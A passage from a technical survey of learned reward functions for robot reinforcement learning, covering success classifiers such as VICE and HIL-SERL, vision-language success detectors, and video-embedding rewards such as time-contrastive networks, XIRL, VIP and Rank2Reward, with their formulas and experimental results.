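The effect is easiest to see without the policy term in the discriminator. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) omits this term and uses the classifier's log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, as the reward. If training samples positives and negatives in equal numbers, the best classifier's odds for an image equal the image's share of the positives divided by its share of the negatives. Suppose every success picture shows the mug on the coaster, and all images of the mug on the coaster look alike.

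| Share of the robot's images with the mug on the coaster | $D$ for those images | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Images with the mug in the wrong place appear only among the negatives, so the classifier's score for them stays near zero and their reward stays strongly negative. The reward for success shrinks as the robot improves, but it remains higher than the reward for failure. Later versions also draw negatives from a buffer of old attempts, which keeps the early failures in the training data.

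Including the policy term keeps $f$ informative at convergence, as in AIRL. In the ideal case, $f$ equals the log-probability of the event up to a constant. Fu and colleagues call the argument approximate because it leaves out the policy's effect on which states the robot visits.

The compromise also relies on the classifier grouping the robot's successes with the user's pictures. A large network can memorise a small set of pictures. If the robot then places a mug on the coaster at a slightly different angle, the resulting image matches none of the user's pictures, and the classifier learns to score it as a failure.

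### VICE-RAQ: adding a few questions

Singh and colleagues removed the need for thousands of examples by letting the robot ask a person about its own results. They call the questions RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active queries, and the combined method VICE-RAQ. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies pictures of the finished task.
2. The robot acts and stores each image, action and next image in a buffer, without a reward.
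3. The classifier trains on the user's pictures as positives and random images from the buffer as negatives.
4. The policy trains on random transitions from the buffer, with rewards computed from the current classifier.
5. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the image with the highest score since the last question. If the user confirms a success, the image joins the positives.

The original VICE trained only on the latest batch of attempts and needed millions of steps. VICE-RAQ is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from attempts by earlier versions of the policy. Because step 4 recomputes the rewards each time, an old attempt loses its reward once the classifier labels it a failure. The discriminator formula requires an action for each positive image, but the user doesn't have to supply one because the method samples it from the current policy.

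A neural network can jump from "failure" to "success" after a tiny change in the image, which would make the reward as uninformative as a sparse one. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the classifier with *mixup*, which blends pairs of images and their labels:

$$\tilde s=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A blend of 70 percent success image and 30 percent failure image gets the label 0.7, so the classifier learns to change its output gradually. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly hurt pushing.

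### Why ask about the likeliest success

Singh and colleagues found that asking about the images the classifier is least sure of, those with a probability near 0.5, worked poorly, although this is the usual advice in active learning. That advice suits a classifier that must be accurate everywhere, but a reward has to be accurate mainly for the high-scoring images the policy is learning to produce. If an image with a score of 0.97 is really a failure, the robot is already learning to produce more images like it. An error at 0.5 does less damage because such images receive less reward. The answer for an uncertain image will also usually be "no", and examples of failure are already plentiful.

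When the robot uses queries alone, a "no" adds a negative example exactly where the policy was exploiting the classifier. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing because the image is already among the negatives, but a "yes" moves a real success to the positives. So in this combined method, VICE deals with false positives, and the queries mostly keep the classifier from learning to reject real successes.

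### Three tasks on a real arm

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint Sawyer arm whose policy saw only an 84-by-84-pixel camera image, without joint angles. The robot had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and insert a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each task started from 80 success pictures. The success rates, over 10 trials each, were:

| Task | Practice | Questions | VICE-RAQ | Queries alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
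|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth over box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book on shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Neither VICE nor the queries worked reliably alone. Training with queries alone uses at most about one in 250 of the images the robot collects, and VICE alone has only the original 80 positive examples. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a policy with a true success rate of 75 percent would still pass all ten trials about 6 percent of the time. Results can also vary between training runs. In simulation, with five runs per method, VICE alone and queries alone each solved the door task in some runs and failed in others, while VICE-RAQ succeeded in nearly all trials across the runs.

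The bookshelf task shows why a classifier can be better than a single goal image. The robot could put the book in any of the shelf's empty slots. A reward for matching one photograph would send the robot to the slot in that photograph, no matter where the robot started, and would count a book in any other slot as a failure. The 80 pictures showed books in different slots, so the classifier could learn what they had in common. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot, which let it start collecting reward sooner.

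VICE's reward depends on how often each kind of success appears among the examples, as *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) points out. If 60 of the 80 pictures showed the left slot and 20 the right, the classifier would give the left slot three times the odds of the right for a robot that visits both equally often. The left slot's reward would be about 1.1 higher, although both slots are equally good. Without further assumptions, maximising this reward doesn't maximise the probability of success. The paper proposes learning the probability of future success directly from the examples, without a separate reward classifier.

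### Keeping the classifier from becoming too good

Later systems made the pictures easier to collect but still had the same imbalance. It is easier for the classifier to tell the robot's images from the user's than for the robot to do the task, especially early in training. As *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) explains, an accurate classifier then gives nearly every attempt the same low score, so the scores don't show the policy which attempts were better. The system in that paper regularises the classifier and takes its positives from the last frames of demonstrations, so the robot doesn't have to copy the whole movement. *REBOOT* (2023), which applies VICE to a robot hand, also reports that mixup and a penalty on steep changes in the classifier's output were essential for learning from images.

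### HIL-SERL goes back to a fixed classifier

The best-known recent results come from a fixed classifier, the kind that scored zero in 2019. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, a person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect about 200 success frames and 1,000 failure frames. If the trained classifier makes mistakes, the person records more frames of the kind it gets wrong. Its accuracy was 95 to 99 percent, depending on the task. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for gripper movements in tasks that involve grasping.

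In HIL-SERL, the policy starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person watches the training and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck. The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each individual task. Imitation learning averaged a 49.7 percent success rate, with the same number of human corrections on most tasks. Most tasks took HIL-SERL 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six.

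Human help seems to make a fixed classifier workable. On the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and corrections, the success rate was 0 percent. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 100 percent for flipping, 48 percent for the memory card and 0 percent for a car dashboard that needs two arms. Corrections probably also reduce how often the policy exploits the classifier, because they keep the robot near situations the classifier has seen, but Luo and colleagues didn't measure this. The classification is also easier than in VICE, because people show the robot how to do the task and the classifier only has to recognise the end of it.

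Even then, a classifier with 97 percent accuracy on individual frames can mistake many failed attempts for successes. If it wrongly accepted 3 percent of failure frames, independently of one another, a failed attempt of 100 frames would have a 95 percent chance of at least one false success. Real errors are less evenly spread, since most frames look nothing like a finished task, but the example shows why the extra frames for false positives matter.

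Rewarding only the result also lets the robot find its own method. HIL-SERL's policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation, because discounting favours reaching the reward sooner. But the robot can also learn a method the designer didn't want, since a picture of the finished task doesn't show how it was done. *Res-HIL* (2026) tested HIL-SERL as a baseline on a task with a prescribed sequence for inserting a lid. HIL-SERL scored 84 percent, but would have scored 100 if other ways of pushing the lid through the opening had counted.

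### When the scene changes

A fixed classifier also becomes less accurate when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the scene twice during training on two tasks, pushing candy and stowing a medicine box. They measured how well the classifier agreed with a person's confirmations of success using *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, where guessing scores 50 percent. The fixed classifier fell to about 46 percent on the first task and 40 percent on the second. A classifier that kept learning from the confirmations ended near 96 and 91 percent.

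EvoHIL treats each confirmed frame as a success and every other frame as a provisional failure. The classifier's own predictions never become positive labels, so it can't reinforce its own false positives. A new version goes into use only if its balanced accuracy on held-out frames exceeds 92 percent, and it then replaces the old one gradually. As in VICE, some real successes end up among the negatives, here because the person was slow or forgot to confirm. If $q(s)$ is the chance that the person confirms a success that looks like $s$, the classifier learns

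$$p(\text{confirmed}\mid s)=q(s)\,p(\text{success}\mid s).$$

A constant $q$ lowers all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The order can change if people confirm less reliably in some scenes than in others.

The agreement figures use these same imperfect labels, so the robot's actual success rate is better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93 percent of pushing trials and 73 percent of stowing trials. Without the updated classifier, the rates were 70 and 47 percent. Each figure comes from one selected policy, so some of the difference may be due to luck in training.

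### Success detectors built on larger models

All these classifiers have to start again for each new task. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, instead trained one large model to answer questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" They started from Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on short clips that people had labelled. For comparison, the robotics team trained a separate small classifier for each of six tasks, in which an arm inserted or removed gears of three sizes. Averaged over the six tasks, the balanced accuracies were:

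| Test | Separate classifiers | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera and scene | 98% | 90% |
| Different camera | 66% | 84% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 88% | 89% |

The scores in the first row are inflated for both methods because that test set included the training episodes. The larger model had an advantage when the camera changed, since three of the six small classifiers fell almost to chance. New tasks were harder. In a simulated household, the fine-tuned model scored 59 percent on instructions it hadn't trained on, compared with 50 percent for a purpose-built detector and about 88 percent for people. On videos of people doing everyday activities, it scored 99 percent on the training clips and 62 percent on new ones.

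Du and colleagues also used the detectors to choose which demonstrations a policy should copy. The small classifier had been more accurate at judging large-gear insertion, but the resulting policies performed similarly, succeeding 33 percent of the time with its choices and 30 percent with Flamingo's. Copying selected demonstrations is an easy test of a detector, because the policy has no chance to learn behavior that exploits the detector's mistakes. Flamingo also required too much computation at the time to run during practice.

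Cost is now a much smaller obstacle. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 recorded episodes. The model judges an attempt from an instruction and ten frames in about a quarter of a second, at a computing cost of roughly 19 cents per thousand attempts. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2 percent on 268 new episodes, all from one model of robot arm. *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of thirteen such detectors, also reports balanced accuracy, because a detector can score well on plain accuracy by always guessing the more common answer.

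A detector with high balanced accuracy can still reward mostly failures when a policy is trained from scratch. Suppose the detector is 95.2 percent accurate on successes and failures alike, and a policy early in training succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts. The detector will accept nine or ten of the successes and about 48 of the 990 failures, so five of every six rewarded attempts are failures. If the policy already succeeds half the time, perhaps because it started from demonstrations, only about one rewarded attempt in twenty is a failure.

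## Rewards from distance in a learned visual space

A success classifier scores only the end of a task, while a video of someone doing the task shows every stage along the way. A robot could in principle earn more reward the closer its camera image is to the video, but that closeness is hard to measure.

Comparing the images pixel by pixel doesn't work. Suppose a video frame shows a white cup covering 1,000 pixels of a dark table. If the robot's camera sees the same cup one cup-width further to the side, 2,000 pixels differ. If somebody takes the cup away, only 1,000 differ, so the empty table counts as the better match. If a person demonstrates the task, the video also shows a hand where the robot has a gripper. The robot can't remove that difference, which may be much larger than the few pixels that show how full the cup is. In their work on perceptual rewards, Sermanet and colleagues add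 that a target image doesn't show which of its aspects matter. A door's colour changes with the light, and a robot might try to match the colour instead of opening the door.

The methods in this section turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed by a neural network, and then measure the distance between embeddings. For pouring, the embedding should ignore the camera angle, the lighting, the background and whose arm is in the picture. It should keep the tilt of the bottle, the contact between hand and bottle, and the amount of liquid in the cup. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that images can't fully determine the forces a task requires. A robot trained with a reward has to find those forces through practice.

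### Ready-made features and a door

The robot described earlier that learned to open a door from videos of a person's hand relied on a network trained to classify photographs. Sermanet, Xu and Levine used about 1.45 million of the network's internal values per frame as features, without retraining it. They had only about a dozen short videos per task.

With so little data, they simplified the maximum entropy model drastically. They assumed that every feature at every moment is independent of all the others and that any sequence of images is physically possible. The sum over all trajectories then splits into one small sum per feature, which has a known formula if the reward is quadratic. Learning the reward only requires the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each feature in the demonstrations, and a feature value $s_i$ earns, up to a constant,

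$$R_i(s_i)=-\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

A feature that hardly varied between demonstrations has a small $\sigma_i$, so departing from its mean costs a lot.

One set of means can't describe a task that looks different at each stage, so the method splits the task first:

1. Cut each video into a chosen number of segments, placing the cuts so that the frames within each segment are as similar as possible.
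2. For each stage, score every feature by $5\,|\mu_i^+-\mu_i^-|-(\sigma_i^++\sigma_i^-)$, where plus marks frames from that stage and minus marks all others. A high score means that the feature differs clearly between the two groups and varies little within them.
3. Keep the 32 best features and build the stage's reward from them.
4. Add up the stage rewards, giving each stage twice the weight of the one before. The first stage earns nothing because the robot starts there.

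When a pouring video was split into two segments, the cut usually fell where the glass was about half full. Classification worked well with 32 to 64 features and failed completely with 8,192 or more, but an ordinary linear classifier that used all the features did slightly better than the selection method. On test videos, its stages overlapped with human labels by 75 percent for the door and 69 percent for pouring. With three stages instead of two, the overlap fell to about half.

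This accuracy was enough for the arm to learn to open the door. It started with a motion that a person had guided by hand, which opened the door about 10 percent of the time. Over 11 rounds of ten attempts each, its success rate rose to 100 percent, about as quickly as with a reward from a sensor on the door. The arm also learned the task when all the videos showed human hands.

The starting motion made the task easier because some attempts already succeeded, and the reward only had to identify the better ones. The researchers tested the pouring reward on recordings but didn't train a robot with it. In one of those recordings, the reward stayed flat while someone filled the glass, probably because the liquid was nearly transparent. The camera also kept the same viewpoint throughout.

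### Two cameras and three frames

In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained the embedding itself not to depend on the viewpoint. The training data is unlabelled video of a task, filmed by two people with synchronised phones. One performs the task and films from their own point of view, while the other walks around filming it.

Training uses three frames at a time. The *anchor* $x^a$ comes from one camera, and the *positive* $x^p$ shows the same moment from the other. The *negative* $x^n$ comes from a different time in the same recording. The network $f$ should satisfy

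$$\|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2+\alpha<\|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2,$$

with a margin $\alpha$ of 0.2. If the squared distance is 0.3 to the positive and 0.4 to the negative, the inequality fails by 0.1, and training moves the positive closer and the negative further away until the gap is large enough.

The anchor and the positive can differ in angle, scale, lighting and background, so the network can't rely on any of these to place them close together. The anchor and the negative usually share the same room, cup and person, so the network can separate them only by what changes over time, such as the position of the hand or the level of the liquid. Without negatives, the network could place the anchor and the positive close together by giving every image the same embedding.

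A *single-view* variant needs only one camera. Its positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and its negatives are at least 0.4 seconds away. The network learns to tell moments apart, but its training examples never show the same moment from two angles.

### Following a demonstration frame by frame

To turn the embedding into a reward, Sermanet and colleagues took one video of a person pouring, filmed from an arbitrary angle. Let $v_t$ be the embedding of its frame at time $t$ and $w_t$ the embedding of the robot's camera image at the same time. The reward is

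$$R(v_t,w_t)=-\alpha\|w_t-v_t\|^2-\beta\sqrt{\gamma+\|w_t-v_t\|^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the margin) and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration and leads to large corrections early in training. But its slope approaches zero as the distance does, so it does little to correct small errors. The second term, similar to a Huber loss, behaves almost like plain distance and keeps its slope until the two embeddings nearly coincide.

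For example, if both weights are 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.0001, slightly reducing a distance of 2 gains about four times as much reward from the squared term as from the second term. At a distance of 0.05, the same reduction gains about ten times as much from the second term as from the squared term. The constant $\gamma$ smooths the corner that plain distance has at zero.

The pouring experiment used an embedding trained on about an hour of video. A third of the video showed people pouring, another third showed them doing other things with cups and bottles, including tipping them over, and the rest showed robot arms handling cups. The robot clips didn't have to show successful pours, but having some of them was important for the network to match a gripper with a hand.

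A seven-joint arm then learned to pour orange beads from a video of a person pouring liquid. It started with random motions, made ten attempts per iteration, and at first spilled most of the beads. It poured consistently after ten iterations, or 100 attempts, and after 20 iterations with a different demonstration video. The robot failed with single-view embeddings, even though these were trained on the same footage. It also failed with features from a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

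A separate test without a robot may explain the difference. For each frame of one pouring video, the researchers found the frame in another video with the closest embedding and measured how far it was from the correct moment. They also checked whether the two frames agreed on five attributes, such as whether liquid was flowing.

| Embedding | Alignment error | Attribute error |
|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, triplets | 18.8% | 21.4% |
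| One camera, triplets | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet features | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Random frame | 28.1% | 54.2% |

The ImageNet features did no better than picking a frame at random, although similar features had worked well enough for the door reward. That reward was trained to use the features that mattered, and the camera was fixed. In this test, the distance included all 2,048 features from the network's last layer, and the viewpoint changed between videos.

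Even the best embedding represented some things much better than others. The two-camera model's error rate was 7.8 percent for whether the hand was touching the bottle, but 31.5 percent for whether the cup contained any liquid, where guessing gives about 48 percent. That version had trained on only 11 minutes of video, so the one used for the robot may have been better. Still, the reward could have depended more on the pouring motion than on the liquid. The robot's controller also received the embedding as an input, so a poor embedding may have hurt it through both the reward and the input.

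The embedding can also let a robot imitate a person's poses without any reward. In another experiment, a robot learned to predict its joint angles from the embedding of its own image, then applied the same prediction to images of a person. When the person crouched, the robot lowered its torso. The average joint error was 32.1 percent, slightly better than the 33.4 percent from training on human-labelled poses. However, the human labels were noisy, and random poses had an error of only 42.4 percent.

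The method has three main limits. It requires synchronised footage, which is rare on the internet. Each task had its own embedding. The reward also compares the robot with the demonstration at the same point in time, so it penalises a robot that works at a different speed. If a demonstration's embedding moves along a straight line at constant speed, a robot that does everything correctly at half speed collects the same total squared penalty over the demonstration's duration as one that stays frozen at the halfway point.

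### Matching frames across speeds and bodies

Different bodies can do the same task at very different speeds. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then into another, either by hand or with a tool. This took 10.8 seconds on average with a bare hand and 38.1 seconds with a pair of clamps. The hand could carry all the pens at once, whereas some of the tools could hold only one.

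Their remedy builds on *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a way to align videos without synchronised cameras. The method needs only several videos of the same action. It takes frame $i$ of one video, finds the closest frame in a second video, and then finds the frame in the first video closest to that one. If the embedding captures the stages of the action, this round trip should end at frame $i$ again.

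Choosing a single closest frame is an abrupt step that gradient training can't handle, so the method uses weighted averages. Let $u_k$ be the embeddings of the first video and $v_j$ those of the second. The soft match of frame $i$ is

$$\tilde v=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{-\|u_i-v_j\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|u_i-v_k\|^2}}.$$

The same formula applied in the other direction gives each frame $k$ of the first video a weight $\beta_k$, according to its distance from $\tilde v$. These weights have a mean position $\mu=\sum_k\beta_k k$ and a spread $\sigma$. Training minimises

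$$\frac{(i-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\lambda\log\sigma.$$

A round trip from frame 30 that ends around frame 32 is penalized much less than one that ends around frame 60 with the same spread. The second term favors a narrower spread. On pouring videos, including the spread raised a score for correct ordering from 0.61 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and $-1$ is fully reversed. A score of 0.85 means that about 92 percent of frame pairs were matched to frames in the right order.

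A match can return to the starting frame and still be wrong, as it would if the alignment ran the second video backwards. The method relies on frames that show the same stage being easier for the network to match. In Dwibedi and colleagues' comparison, it aligned pouring videos better than a single-view time-contrastive network when both were trained from scratch (0.75 against 0.66). When both started from ImageNet features, the time-contrastive network was slightly ahead, and combining the two methods worked best. The comparison didn't include the two-camera version.

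In XIRL, Zakka and colleagues trained such an embedding $\phi$ on videos of several bodies doing the same task. They averaged the embeddings of the last frames of all the videos to get a goal $g$, and used the reward

$$r(s)=-\frac1\kappa\|\phi(s)-g\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ rescales the distances to suit the learning algorithm. An image now earns the same reward whenever it occurs. A slow robot still pays for each additional step, but it doesn't have to keep pace with a recording.

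The main test was a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task with four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper. The long stick could push all three pieces of debris at once and needed 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. The researchers learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of three bodies, then used it to train the fourth. The fourth body learned faster with this reward than with the other learned rewards, including a classifier of final frames. It also learned at least as fast as with the true reward, the fraction of debris in the target zone, probably because the true reward doesn't change until a piece arrives.

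A simulated arm also learned to push a puck using a reward derived from videos of real human hands. It needed less practice than with an earlier method that relied on people to pair human and robot frames. But Zakka and colleagues didn't train a policy on a real robot. On real videos, they only checked that the scores made sense. For instance, a person who left the pens in the first cup earned about half the reward of someone who finished.

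Using the last frames as the goal assumes that every demonstration succeeded. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) examines cases where some failed, and uses human feedback to align the embedding. When a task can end in visibly different ways, as with the book that could go into any empty slot, the average of the finished states may also not resemble any of them unless the network has learned to place them all together. The later *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) still uses both the cycle-consistency loss and the distance to an averaged goal.

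### One reward for many tasks

XIRL still needs a new embedding for each task. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) introduced DVD, a single model trained for many tasks. DVD receives two videos and estimates the probability that they show the same task. A fixed video network computes an embedding of each video, and a smaller network learns how to measure the similarity between the embeddings.

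The human videos came from Something-Something, a public collection of about 220,000 clips with labels such as "closing something". Crowd workers filmed the clips using varied objects, rooms and camera angles. Chen and colleagues mixed these clips with a small number of robot recordings and sampled the two sources about equally often. Because a pair could combine a human video with a robot video, the model had to learn what the two videos had in common.

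For each task, the robot receives one video of a person doing it. A separate network predicts what the camera would see after each of many possible action sequences. DVD scores each predicted video against the person's, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

The researchers tested this on a small real arm that had trained beside a file cabinet and now faced a toy kitchen. Closing the kitchen door was a familiar kind of task, and pushing a tissue box to the left was new. The successes out of 20 trials were:

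| Videos used to train DVD | Close the door | Push the box left |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5 | 5 |
| Robot only | 5 | 6 |
| Robot and 2 human tasks | 7 | 7 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13 | 14 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 9 | 11 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10 | 9 |

Human videos clearly helped, even those of unrelated tasks. With so few trials, the drop after six tasks could be chance, and the best row probably overstates how well the method works. In simulation, with 300 trials per task, the average success rate on new tasks rose from 33 percent without human videos to 55 percent with nine human tasks, then fell to 46 percent with twelve.

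The robot recordings mattered too. A classifier trained only on human videos succeeded in 4 of 20 trials on the real door, about the same as random actions. In simulation, 20 robot recordings per task worked nearly as well as 120. All the tasks were coarse, though. A label such as "closing something" doesn't specify how far the door has to close, so a model that learns to tell closing from pushing may not learn to tell a shut door from one left slightly open.

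### Where these embeddings are used now

Distance to a goal image was still used after 2021, for example in VIP (covered in the next section). But according to Zhang and colleagues, most rewards that track progress now use a goal described in a sentence. A goal image or demonstration can show physical details that are hard to put into words, but somebody has to supply it. Comparisons with it are also still sensitive to changes in viewpoint, body, object appearance and layout, the same differences that time-contrastive networks were meant to remove.

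Rewards learned from human video have also moved away from distance to a goal. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a reward based on the motion a human demonstrator would prefer at each step. An hour of practice with this reward raised a real robot's success rate by more than 30 percent.

Researchers have also aligned human and robot videos to train policies directly. *BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) uses cycle-consistency to find matching segments of human and robot demonstrations. It follows Donahue and Elhamifar's 2024 version of the method, which handles repeated actions better. If a person picks up several objects in turn, one frame may match several moments in the other video, and the original method would average these into an embedding that matches none of them. The 2024 version keeps the possible matches separate.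 In BATCH, the network also learns to give little weight to frames with no counterpart, such as those showing a person doing something unrelated.

A policy trained on the matched pairs did 45 percent better on average than one trained on the same kinds of data without the alignment method. The tests covered two real tasks, in situations that appeared only in the human videos. The robot's own demonstrations included actions, so this approach needs no reward or trial and error.

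However, removing every difference between bodies can harm a policy. If a hand and a gripper near the same cup produce identical embeddings, a shared network has to choose the same action for both. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) concludes that this must fail when people and robots move very differently, and gives each body some of its own network weights. This is less of a problem for a reward, because a half-full cup is equally far from the goal whether a hand or a gripper is pouring.

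## Rewards from the order of frames in a video

In a video of a successful pour, the cup is empty in the first frame and full in the last. A later frame usually shows the task closer to completion than an earlier one, so the clock provides a label for every frame. The simplest way to use it is to train a network to predict, for frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames, the fraction

$$y_t=\frac{t}{T}.$$

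Each frame's label is its position as a fraction of the video's length, so in a 200-frame video, frame 50 has the label 0.25 and frame 150 has the label 0.75. A network trained on these labels estimates progress from a new image, and that estimate can serve as a dense reward. Nobody has to record actions, photograph failures or score frames by hand, but the labels are right only if the task advances at a steady rate.

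### Counting back from the end

Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, labelled each demonstrated state by how many steps remained until the goal:

$$f(s_t)=\delta^{\,T-t},\qquad \delta=0.95.$$

The last state gets 1, a state ten steps earlier gets 0.60, and one fifty steps earlier gets 0.08. Unlike with $t/T$, a slow start doesn't change the labels of later states.

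As in GAIL and VICE, the robot's own states serve as negative examples, here with a target of 0. If the robot visits a state as often as the demonstrator does, the best prediction is halfway between 0 and the demonstrator's target of $\delta^{\,T-t}$, which is $\delta^{\,T-t}/2$. Unlike GAIL's reward, which is flat at that point, the predicted proximity still rises towards the goal.

The reward is the increase in proximity at each step, minus a penalty:

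$$R(s_t,s_{t+1})=f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)-\lambda\,U(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $f$ is the average prediction of five networks and $U$ is the standard deviation among their predictions. A high score is more likely to be an error where the networks disagree, and the penalty steers the robot away from those states.

The tests were all in simulation, and in the manipulation tasks the networks received object positions instead of camera images. In a navigation task whose demonstrations covered only a quarter of the possible starts and goals, the method succeeded almost every time, compared with about 60 percent for behavioural cloning and 30 percent for GAIL. When starting positions varied more than in the demonstrations, it picked up a block about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for cloning, the best alternative. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) argues that the zero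 target for the robot's own states discourages exploration, because a state on a shorter route than the demonstrator's also gets a low score.

### VIP: a value function from video without actions

Goal proximity requires demonstrations of each task. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method meant to provide a single reward for many tasks. VIP learns from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people's everyday activities.

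VIP treats every clip as an attempt to reach its own last frame, $g$. Suppose each step before $g$ costs 1, so the reward $r$ is $-1$ until the person gets there. The value $V(o)$ of a frame $o$ is then minus the discounted number of steps left. With $\gamma=0.98$, a frame one step from the goal has a value of $-1$, a frame ten steps away $-9.1$, and a frame a hundred steps away $-43$. Learning such values normally requires knowing the actions, which the videos don't contain. The derivation gets rid of them as follows:

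1. Describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d(o,a)$, scaled to give shares of time. Look for the $d$ that maximises the average reward minus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_D)$, a measure of how far $d$ departs from the behaviour in the videos, $d_D$.
2. The shares have to be physically consistent, since the time spent at an observation must match how often the policy starts there or arrives there. Attach a Lagrange multiplier $V(o)$ to this condition for each observation. With $o_0$ as the first frame and $o'$ as the next one, the objective becomes
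$$(1-\gamma)E[V(o_0)]+E_d\left[r+\gamma V(o')-V(o)\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_D).$$
3. For any fixed $V$, the best $d$ weights the recorded behaviour by the exponential of the bracket, much like the one-step problem with entropy. Substituting it leaves
$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)E[V(o_0)]+\log E_D\left[e^{\,r+\gamma V(o')-V(o)}\right].$$
If each action has one certain outcome, this expression needs only pairs of consecutive frames.
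4. Instead of training a separate network for $V$, set it to minus the distance between two embeddings, $V(o)=-D(o)$ with $D(o)=\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|$.

Training adjusts the embedding $\phi$ to make the minimum in step 3 as large as possible. After a change of sign, and a bound that makes the calculation more stable, the loss to minimise is

$$(1-\gamma)E[D(o_0)]+\log E\left[e^{\,1+\gamma D(o')-D(o)}\right].$$

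The paper prints this loss with the signs of the last two distances swapped, but that version doesn't follow from its derivation. The first term pulls the first frame of a clip towards the last. The second penalises steps that don't bring the embedding closer to the goal. Its exponential is about 1.02 if the distance to the goal falls from 5 to 4.1 in one step, and about 2.5 if the distance stays at 5. The balance between the two terms makes the distance shrink smoothly over the clip.

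A user then supplies a goal image, and the robot's reward at each step is the reduction in distance to that image, $D(o_t)-D(o_{t+1})$. Ma and colleagues show that this equals $-(1-\gamma)D(o_{t+1})$ plus a potential-based shaping bonus, which does not change which policy is best. The best policy is therefore the same as if the reward were minus the distance to the goal image.

VIP did well for its time. On simulated kitchen tasks, a planner that searched for the action sequence with the highest reward succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and 44 percent with a larger search. With rewards from other pretrained embeddings, a larger search often gave worse results because it found more action sequences that the rewards wrongly scored highly. On a real arm, policies learned from about 20 demonstrations per task, with more weight on actions that VIP scored highly. In ten trials per task, this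 raised success over plain cloning on the same embedding from 50 to 100 percent for closing a drawer, 50 to 90 for pushing a bottle, 10 to 60 for placing a toy melon and 20 to 90 for folding a towel. An embedding trained with VIP's method on the robot demonstrations alone failed every time, so the human videos were essential.

LIV, a 2023 successor from the same group, places sentences and images in one embedding space, so a written instruction can replace the goal image.

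### Ordering pairs of frames

A network can also learn which of two frames comes later without learning how much later. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to give each frame a score $u(s)$, using pairs of frames from the same video and the pairwise comparison loss that T-REX uses for whole recordings. Each pair is labeled only by which frame comes later, so the labels don't change if the demonstrator speeds up or slows down. If the demonstrator pauses, the network can give the identical frames the same score, whereas $t/T$ assigns them different targets.

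The network trains only on successful videos, and in a two-dimensional maze it gave high scores to areas that the demonstrators had never visited. Yang and colleagues therefore penalised the policy for visiting different states from the demonstrators. A discriminator $D_\phi(s)$, trained as in GAIL to separate the two groups, supplies the penalty. The reward is

$$r(s)=\log p(s)+\alpha\log\frac{D_\phi(s)}{1-D_\phi(s)},\qquad p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}},$$

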